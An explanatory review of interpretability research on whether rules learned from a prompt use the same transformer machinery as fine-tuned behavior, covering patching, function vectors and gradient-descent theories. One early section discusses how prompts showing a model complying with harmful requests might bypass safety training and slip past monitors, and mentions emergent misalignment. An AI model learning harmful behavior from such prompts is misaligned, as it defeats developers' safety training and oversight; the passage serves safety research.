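# Whether rules learned from a prompt use the same internal machinery as trained-in behavior

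## The question and what would count as the same machinery

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It can learn a rule in two ways. Developers can train it on examples, which changes the numbers that make up the model, or a user can put examples or instructions in the prompt, which leaves those numbers unchanged and often works just as well for the length of that text. Both methods can produce the same behavior, but researchers have only partly established whether they use the same parts and representations inside the model.

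Antonyms are a convenient example. A capable model shown "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, vanish →" continues with "appear". A copy of that model, trained further on a long list of words and their opposites, also answers "appear" when shown only "vanish →".

### What a transformer does with a prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a particular text.

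The running vector for each token is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

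$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$. After the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so 448 heads contribute to the sum. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can delete or swap one term and watch what happens to the answer.

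### Learning from the prompt and learning by training

In-context learning is a model's adaptation to examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In-weights learning stores a rule or fact in the weights, so the model can use it without a reminder in the prompt. Most in-weights learning happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict a large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual kind, the dataset pairs inputs with target answers, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable.

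LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 correction needs 65,536.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three methods for the stage after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference training compares whole responses and makes the ones people prefer more likely and the others less likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits problems where a program can check the answer. Safety training is any use of these methods meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. Lambert counts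 safety among the early successes of preference training.

### The trivial answer and the real question

In one sense the machinery is always shared, so some overlap is certain before any experiment. Lincroft and colleagues point out that each run of a model uses only its trained weights and the text of the prompt. A model that infers "give the opposite" from three pairs does so with weights set by training, and the fine-tuned copy has nearly the same weights.

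The question is whether the fine-tuned model applies the rule through the same internal steps as the prompted model. Suppose that in the prompted model, some attention heads read the three pairs and write a state at the last token indicating that an opposite is needed, and later layers respond by looking up the opposite of "vanish". Fine-tuning might teach the copy to write that same state without the pairs. It might instead change the later layers so that they produce opposites by default, without that state. Or both models could use the knowledge of opposites from pretraining and differ only in what triggers its use, so the answer can vary between stages of the computation.

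This matters for safety training because developers finish that training before the model receives most of its prompts. A prompt can include examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If the model learns this behavior through the components and directions that safety training adjusted, the training has some influence over it, and a monitor built to detect a trained-in bad trait might also detect the prompted version. If prompts work through other parts, a model could pass every test of its trained behavior and still learn harmful behavior from a prompt. Even if the machinery is shared, a prompt could counteract safety training by pushing the same internal quantity the other way. The same question applies to emergent misalignment, which researchers first found with fine-tuning and in which narrow bad examples lead to broad bad behavior.

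### Ablation and patching

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of intervention, ablation and patching. Ablation removes a component's output by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. Patching replaces the output with the same component's output from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while replacing one chosen activation with its saved value. For antonyms, the source prompt could contain the three correct pairs, and the second prompt could contain the same pairs with their answers shuffled to remove the rule.

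If the patched run gives antonyms again, the activation was sufficient to restore the rule. Patching the other way, from the shuffled run into the correct one, shows whether the activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can apply the rule alone, patching one will restore the rule in the shuffled run but won't break it in the correct run. The reverse happens when the rule needs both heads.

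### Four tests of sameness

**Shared components.** A researcher can ablate each head in the prompted model and in the fine-tuned copy, then compare which heads' removal hurts performance most. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used patching to make a similar comparison between tasks given by examples and the same tasks given by instructions. The two kinds of prompt shared seven of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the top heads differed, but two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

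A high overlap between the components behind two behaviors can be weak evidence that they use the same machinery. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits, the sets of components responsible for a behavior, for six tasks in five models. At the level of heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit under one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more under the other. Many of these components serve every task, so an overlap between the prompted and fine-tuned antonym models is evidence of shared machinery only if it exceeds their overlap with an unrelated task's circuit. The circuits also have to be found with the same method, because the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one method's circuits for two different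 tasks overlapped by 0.56. Intermediate overlaps are also hard to interpret. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), two tasks' circuits shared 0.58 of their nodes, yet the first circuit reproduced 0.61 of the model's performance on the second task, while the second circuit reproduced only 0.2 of its performance on the first.

Low overlap is also only weak evidence that the machinery differs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents self-repair, in which another attention layer compensates when a researcher ablates one, so ablation understates what the missing layer normally does. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed one task through pretraining and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Fine-tuning could likewise move part of an algorithm to different heads without changing the algorithm itself.

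**Shared vectors.** Here the researcher asks whether the prompted model and the copy hold the rule as the same direction in the residual stream. Early evidence suggests they don't, since *IA2* (2025) reports that prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples produced activations that did not align. It is unclear how much a mismatch proves, because networks can compute the same function with different hidden vectors. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show this for a two-layer linear network, whose output is $W_2W_1x$ and whose hidden representation is $W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$ other than the identity, changes the hidden vectors but not the output. They had enough freedom to arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without affecting the task. Similar representations can also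 serve different functions.

Networks that must withstand noise in their weights have less of this freedom. A fine-tuned copy starts with the original's weights and therefore its coordinates, so a mismatch between the two should be stronger evidence of different machinery than a mismatch between two networks trained from scratch.

Comparing components and comparing vectors can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared how CodeLlama-13B handles "the peach is in Box 1" and "put the watch into Box 1". Two of the four groups of attention heads involved shared almost no heads between the statements, yet one of those two functioned the most similarly when the researchers swapped it from one statement to the other. The subspace (a small set of directions) that carried position information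 for one statement also worked for the other.

**Transfer by patching** tests whether a state from one model works in the other, as it should if both represent the rule in the same way. Patching within a single model works to a degree. Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's last-token state at layer 12 over many antonym prompts, then added that average to its state on prompts with no examples. GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Their function vectors, built from the outputs of a few attention heads, do better. To compare a prompted rule with a trained one, a researcher would insert a state from the fine-tuned copy into the original model. Success would mean that the original's later layers can use the state that fine-tuning taught the copy to produce. The two runs must use different words, because otherwise the patch may carry over the answer "appear" rather than the rule.

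This is stronger evidence than similarity because it shows an effect, but it can still mislead. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, where they can set off pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text. To measure this risk, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways in four models and tested a method that searches for the best direction to intervene on. On a pronoun task, when a planted pathway drove neurons visibly outside their normal range, that pathway supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of the method's successes.

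In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, one restricted form of the search showed them in about 30% of its successful interventions on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen's check often misses pathways that keep each neuron within its usual range, so the low figures don't rule the problem out. Still, the results suggest that vectors optimized to work deserve more suspicion than a state that was simply copied. A failed patch is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have picked the wrong layer. Davidson and colleagues think this happened with their instruction vectors in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

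**Matching behavior.** The last test compares only the models' outputs. It gives both antonym models words in French, words in the middle of a sentence, and words like "purple" that have no clear opposite, then checks whether they make the same mistakes. Agreement on easy cases is almost no evidence of shared machinery. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built 600 transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. All of them scored above 96%, though they used six different procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a measure of whether two models share a procedure, the sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting ones. Sameness is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how finely one describes the algorithm.

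Disagreement is more informative if the comparison is fair, but many earlier comparisons were not. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists studies that fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, or that fine-tuned small models and prompted larger ones. Even in a fair comparison, the same machinery may apply the rule more weakly in one model than in the other, and that alone could make one model fail more often.

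### Recognizing a task and learning one

GPT-J knew what opposites were long before anyone showed it three pairs. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition: the examples tell the model which familiar task to perform. Task learning means taking a new mapping from the examples, such as a code in which animals get a 3 and tools get an 8. Under pure recognition, it makes no difference which answer belongs to which input:

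$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The study separated recognizing a task from learning one, using 16 classification datasets. When the examples had random labels, models could rely only on recognition. Even models with 350 million weights beat chance, but neither larger models nor more examples helped much. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, reassigned for every prompt, models could rely only on learning. Accuracy then rose with model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples two of the largest models did as well as they did with the true labels. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the sizes at which learning appeared are only of historical interest.

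The boundary between recognition and learning is open to dispute. Pan and colleagues concede that what looks like learning might be an advanced form of recognition, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports the stronger view that examples only ever locate tasks the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also shift the balance between the two. In work the survey covers, fine-tuning on instructions strengthened a model's reliance on the familiar meanings of labels more than its ability to learn new mappings.

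Some evidence suggests that task recognition and task learning are separate inside the model. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to largely different attention heads in Llama3-8B. When they ablated the top 3% of recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top learning heads lowered that share by only about 10%, while accuracy dropped by about 30%. However, they define the two abilities slightly differently. They count only knowing the set of possible labels as recognition, so choosing "positive" for a glowing film review counts as learning, even though the model could do that from pretraining.

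Whether prompting and fine-tuning share machinery may well depend on whether the task is familiar or an arbitrary code. For a familiar task such as antonyms, both only need to select something the weights already contain, and they could plausibly do so by setting the same internal state. The weights don't already contain an arbitrary code, so the prompted model has to work it out from the examples each time, and the fine-tuned copy has to store it. Finding shared machinery for antonyms would therefore not establish it for the code, which would need a separate test.

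## Theories that equate a prompt with a change in weights

The most direct way to show that prompting and fine-tuning share machinery would be to prove that processing examples in a prompt amounts to training on them. Since 2022, several groups have proved versions of this claim. The proofs are sound, but those for realistic transformers explain much less about how a model learns than those for simplified models.

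### One training step inside one attention layer

The clearest result comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which studies regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$. Suppose the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), then the query 3. The rule is doubling, so the right answer is 6.

Start with training. Take a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$ and begins at $w = 0$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is half the sum of the squared misses, then

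$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (wx_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (wx_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. A step of size 0.1 raises $w$ to 1, and the model predicts 3 for the query. A second step would raise $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and with further steps the prediction would approach 6.

Now leave all weights alone and use attention. An attention head computes a key and a value for each token in the prompt, and a query vector for the current token. It scores each token by multiplying its key with the query vector, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Let the key be $x_i$, the value $0.1\,y_i$ and the query vector the new input, 3. The head's output is

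$$\sum_i 0.1\,y_i\,(x_i \cdot 3) = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 3$$

The two routes agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Training adds up the products $y_i x_i$ to get a weight and then applies it to the query. Attention applies each product to the query and then adds up the results, so the weight $w = 1$ never exists anywhere in the layer. The full construction also handles vectors and a starting weight other than zero, in which case each value holds the starting model's error on that example. (Its loss is an average over examples instead of a sum, so it needs a step size of 0.2 to reach 3.)

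This is linear attention, which omits the softmax function that ordinary transformers apply to the scores so that they are positive and add up to one. Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into attention weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the head would return a weighted average of the values instead of the sum that gradient descent requires.

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples each. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction, and its errors matched those of gradient descent even on inputs from a wider range than it had trained on. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for this match by showing that the best possible weights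 for one linear layer on data of this kind implement one step of gradient descent.

The match with gradient descent gets weaker as the model becomes more realistic. Networks with two or five linear layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent, and the researchers had to add a transformation of the inputs to each step to describe what the networks did. The construction also assumes that each token contains both an input and its answer. When they were in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only as well as one step of gradient descent, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each answer next to its input. The agreement was good with softmax attention, but better with linear attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

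### Extending the claim to GPT

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the broader claim that pretrained GPT models learn from a prompt by "implicit finetuning". They also drop the softmax. An attention head's output then splits into two parts:

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $W_0q$ is what the head would output without the examples, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of the $i$-th example token. Each $v_i k_i^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes the weights by a sum of outer products, each combining an input with an error. Dai and colleagues conclude that the examples act as an update to $W_0$, with the values in the role of gradients.

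The match is only in form. Each value in the regression construction was the error on an example, but GPT's values come from pretraining, and the derivation doesn't establish that they measure an error or that their sum would reduce one. Dai and colleagues present this step as an analogy and concede that attention with softmax may work in a more complex way.

Their evidence therefore comes from experiments. They compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and found similarities in the activations, but they had restricted the fine-tuning to resemble the theory, changing only the key and value matrices and using each example once. Accuracy still differed widely. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning on up to 32 examples, and 92.7% with the same examples in its prompt.

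Dai and colleagues also applied momentum, a technique that averages gradients over successive training steps, to the values in attention. In a model with 350 million weights, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But this kind of averaging favors recent tokens, and they note that favoring recent tokens was already known to help language models. The gain is therefore weak evidence that learning from a prompt works like gradient descent.

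### An exact identity for ordinary attention

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, removed the need for linear attention. They consider a block in which attention feeds an MLP, and the MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the context, and let $\delta$ be the shift that the context causes. With the context, the MLP computes $W(a + \delta)$. The question is whether some change to $W$ would produce the same result from $a$ alone:

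$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta$$

Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest, judged by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The identity is exact whenever $a$ isn't zero, and it doesn't depend on how the attention layer works.

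For example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix},\quad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad \text{so}\quad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the context and the original weights, the MLP computes $W(1, 1) = (1, 2)$. Without the context but with the changed weights, it computes $(W + \Delta W)(1, 0)$, which is also (1, 2).

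Now take a second query with $a = (0, 1)$ and the same $\delta$. The context should change the MLP's result from (0, 2) to (0, 4), but the matrix above leaves it at (0, 2). The formula gives a different change for this query:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

No single matrix works for every query. The sum of the two changes works for the first two queries, but a third query, $a = (1, 1)$, is the sum of those two and also needs $\Delta W\,a = (0, 2)$. Any matrix that gives (0, 2) for each of the first two must give (0, 4) for the third. The identity therefore describes a new set of weights for each query, whereas fine-tuning produces one set for all of them.

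In this example, adding the constant $W\delta = (0, 2)$ to the MLP's bias (a fixed vector that a layer adds to its result) would solve the problem for every query, because $\delta$ stays the same. In a transformer, $\delta$ usually varies with the query, because the query determines how much attention each context token receives. How much it varies has to be measured, and this affects whether one fixed vector can make a model perform a task, as the function vectors of Todd and colleagues do to some extent.

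A fixed weight change can also approximate the effect of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues used a one-layer transformer trained on regression and fitted a single matrix of weight changes to as many as 100 queries for the same context. As the number of queries grew, the output of the model with changed weights approached that of the prompted model, including on queries not used in the fitting.

The basic identity leaves out skip connections, which carry a real transformer's attention output past the MLP and directly into the residual stream. To account for them, the researchers also add $\delta$ to a bias in each block. With the weight and bias changes in every layer, a ten-layer transformer without the context reproduced the prompted model's intermediate outputs to within about one part in a million.

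Such precision isn't evidence that the model learns by changing weights, because the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which has not learned how to use examples. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes the weight change. They also rewrite the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that a suitable loss makes this possible for any sequence of additive changes.

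Their comparison with real training is more relevant to whether the machinery is shared. They took a transformer pretrained on regression, calculated the weight changes implied by a growing prompt, and separately fine-tuned the MLP on the same examples. Error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the two kinds of weight change pointed in similar directions. The result could have been different, but the model was small and had trained only on regression.

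### The prompt as evidence about a familiar task

A rival account needs no change of weights, even an implicit one. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that pretraining documents tend to stay coherent over long stretches. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer a hidden "concept" that runs through the whole document. On their account a prompt full of examples triggers the same inference, and the model predicts by weighing every concept $c$ it knows:

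$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model has learned only two rules, "double the number" and "add one", and assigns them equal probability. The example (1, 2) fits both rules, so the probabilities don't change. The example (2, 4) rules out adding one, so the model answers 6 to the query 3. A single step of gradient descent gave 3. Choosing between rules the model has already learned is what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

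The two accounts don't always disagree, however. Suppose the model instead considers every possible slope $w$, with a bell-shaped prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and assumes that the answers contain noise of variance 5. Its average slope after the two examples is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + 5} = \frac{10}{5 + 5} = 1$$

It predicts 3, the same as one step of gradient descent. The Bayesian account specifies which conclusion a model should draw from its examples, and gradient descent is one procedure that can reach or approximate that conclusion.

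Xie and colleagues tested their idea on a small artificial dataset, where both transformers and LSTMs learned in context. LSTMs are an older type of network that can work without attention, so in-context learning didn't require the attention-based gradient step described above, at least in this setting.

Researchers disagree about whether large models behave like Bayesians. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that imitated the ideal Bayesian predictor even on kinds of functions absent from their pretraining, but *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. When the order of examples carries no information, this property requires a Bayesian's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more example, so a model whose forecasts drift in a predictable direction isn't updating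 consistently.

If the account is roughly right, fine-tuning and prompting could act on the same belief, with training setting its starting point and the prompt revising it. Researchers have since built scaling laws on this idea. Under this account, fine-tuning and prompting would change the same quantity inside the model, but not necessarily through the same components.

### Objections from pretrained models

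In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the theorists had conflated two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on the examples. The second is that transformers trained on ordinary text do this for any well-defined task. The regression construction proves the first claim, but "implicit finetuning" in GPT requires something close to the second. They also point out that the regression models were trained on exactly the kind of prompts they were later tested on, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

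Some of their objections concern the constructed weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction's key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's real matrices are far denser. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues had already noted, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. A stronger objection is that the constructed weights include the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt.

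The order of the examples provides a better test. Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores order, so swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) still gives 3. Shen and colleagues showed LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning, even with training methods that are sensitive to order. This also fits poorly with the simplest Bayesian account, in which the order of independent examples doesn't matter, although Xie and colleagues' models were sensitive to order too.

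Finally, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples that they put in its prompt and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The prompted and fine-tuned models agreed less than the prompted model did with itself when the examples were reordered. The gap remained when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where the theory suggests an implicit model might be. But they trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting and is far from the few small steps in the theory. Accuracy on the news task was only 42% after fine-tuning on eight examples, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a handful of examples differs from prompting with them, but weaker evidence against a smaller implicit update. Shen and colleagues could not search every subset of weights for such an update,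 and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

Neither group they criticized appears to have published a direct reply. Dherin and colleagues later derived an identity that avoids the objections about special weights and restricted prompts, but only because it holds for every model, including those that learn nothing from their examples.

### Which weights fine-tuning can change

Even if prompting isn't a form of fine-tuning, the same weights have to support both. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) works out how the two interact in a single layer of linear attention. The layer first trains on prompts with many examples of randomly drawn regression rules. Fine-tuning then teaches it one particular rule, $\theta_0$, using queries with no examples. The layer has a query–key matrix, which scores each example by comparing it with the query, and a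 value matrix, which determines what each token contributes.

Before fine-tuning, the layer predicts zero when it has no examples, since positive and negative rules are equally common. If fine-tuning can change all the layer's weights, the optimal weights that Lee and colleagues derive store $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and erase the comparison between inputs, so every token gets the same score. The layer then predicts perfectly when the prompt contains only the query. When the prompt also contains examples, even of the rule the layer has just learned, it averages over all of them equally. Their contributions cancel out and the query's share shrinks, so the prediction falls toward zero and becomes less accurate.

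Freezing the query–key matrix and training only the value matrix avoids most of the damage. With many examples of some rule $\theta$ in the prompt and $d$ numbers in each input, the layer then predicts

$$\Big(\theta + \frac{1}{d+4}\,\theta_0\Big)^{\!\top} x$$

The prompted rule and the trained rule come from different weights and add in the output. With five inputs, the trained rule counts for a ninth as much as the prompted one. The table gives the average squared error that the formulas imply for this case, with noise of variance 0.1 and a rule $\theta_0$ of length one. The lowest possible error is 0.10, and always predicting zero gives 1.10.

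| Weights changed by fine-tuning | No examples, trained rule | Many examples, trained rule | Many examples, opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, also training on prompts with examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

One obvious remedy is to include prompts with examples of $\theta_0$ in the fine-tuning data. The last row shows that this improves in-context learning of that rule but worsens it for the opposite rule.

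A test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supports the theory only in part. Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the model on humanities questions without examples, then measured its accuracy with seven examples in the prompt. Changing the query, key and value matrices together lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points on humanities questions and 5.1 on science and mathematics. Changing only the value matrix reduced these losses to 2.4 and 0.4 points, while raising accuracy on humanities questions without examples by 6.6 points. The theory implies that the query–key comparison is the part to protect, but changing only the key matrix gave better results on both sets of questions than changing only the value matrix. It lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on humanities and raised it by 2.3 on science and mathematics. The model also learned less with this change, gaining only 2.8 points on humanities questions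 without examples, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A deep model with softmax and MLPs may also have other places to store a rule and other ways to use examples, which a single linear layer can't represent.

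## Small transformers that learn in context and in their weights

Researchers can use theory to identify weights that would support both kinds of learning, but ordinary training may not produce them. To see what it does produce, they train small transformers from scratch on artificial data where the network can read the answer from the prompt or recall it from earlier training. Because they control all the data and save the network at many points, they can watch both abilities form.

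### The standard design

Most of these studies adapt a design from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The design uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the network must predict. Every character keeps its label throughout training, so the network can memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character also appears three times among the first eight, so the network can copy the label instead. A second character appears three times as well, which prevents the network from succeeding by picking the most common label.

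Two tests distinguish the strategies. The test of in-context learning uses two characters that the network has never seen and randomly labels one 0 and the other 1, so guessing is right half the time. The test of in-weights learning uses familiar characters and labels but leaves the queried character out of the context. Guessing there is right about once in 1,600 tries.

In a 12-layer transformer, a larger share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did using many drawings of each character instead of one. These changes either make the context more useful or make labels harder to memorize.

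When all characters were equally common, the network ended up with one ability or the other. It kept both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequency proportional to 1/rank, roughly as for words in natural languages. In that case, it memorized the ten most common characters and read the labels of new ones from the context. This skewed distribution may partly explain why large language models also have both abilities. However, the tests measure only accuracy, and a network could pass both with either shared or separate components.

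Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never learned in context on this data, though Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did on a different dataset.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same kind of network for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. All their training sequences were bursty, so copying was always enough. In-context learning appeared and peaked, but then disappeared, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose and the training loss kept falling. Training on more characters delayed the decline, but adding layers had no consistent effect. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent the decline for the full length of training.

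They suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. In-context learning did fade more slowly in networks with a wider stream. Width didn't consistently help networks that could use only in-context learning, so the benefit probably came from reduced competition. Penalizing only the MLP weights also slowed the fading, but penalizing only the attention weights did not. Since earlier work had located stored facts in MLPs, the two strategies seemed to be separate mechanisms competing with each other.

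### What the late strategy computes

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) changed that picture by reproducing the fading in a network small enough to analyze part by part. The network has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contains two labeled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters. The researchers used four tests, shown here for a network that has learned in training that character X has label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. The query is always X.

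| Test | Context | In-context learning | Pure in-weights learning | Late strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | guess | guess |
| Character and label absent | Y 25, Z 26 | guess | 24 | guess |
| Only the label present | Y 24, Z 26 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

The late strategy was a hybrid. By the end of training, the network picked the correct label 98.7% of the time when that label appeared in the prompt beside the wrong character. When the label was absent, a network trained even longer was right only 0.08% of the time. The network has memorized which label belongs to each character, but it can use that knowledge only if the label is somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

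Both strategies have two steps. For in-context learning on "X 24, Y 25, X", heads in the first layer copy each image into the label after it, so the token for 24 now also carries X. From the query, which is the final X, a head in the second layer finds the label that carries X and copies that label, 24, to the output. This second-layer head is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes what followed it.

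In the late strategy, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the image before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert the label 24 into something like a typical image of its character, though they could not confirm this directly. The second-layer head still attends to the label whose contents match the query and copies it.

### How they established the sharing

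The main evidence comes from swapping weights between checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Singh and colleagues took each checkpoint and replaced its second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. After an initial flat period, the swap hardly changed behavior, even at checkpoints where in-context learning dominated, so a second layer from a network that used the late strategy could still carry out in-context learning. When they instead fixed the first layer and input weights at one checkpoint, behavior stayed as it was at that checkpoint, whichever checkpoint the second layer came from. The change of strategy therefore happens almost entirely in the first layer.

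This is stronger evidence than an overlap between heads, but it is about two strategies at different times in one training run, rather than a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy.

Sharing also explains why in-context learning appears even though the network later abandons it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network barely learned. When the researchers gave it the finished second layer from the standard run and held that layer fixed, it learned quickly. That layer had already been through a period of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data for the late strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences worked, but earlier ones were not formed enough and later ones were too specialized.

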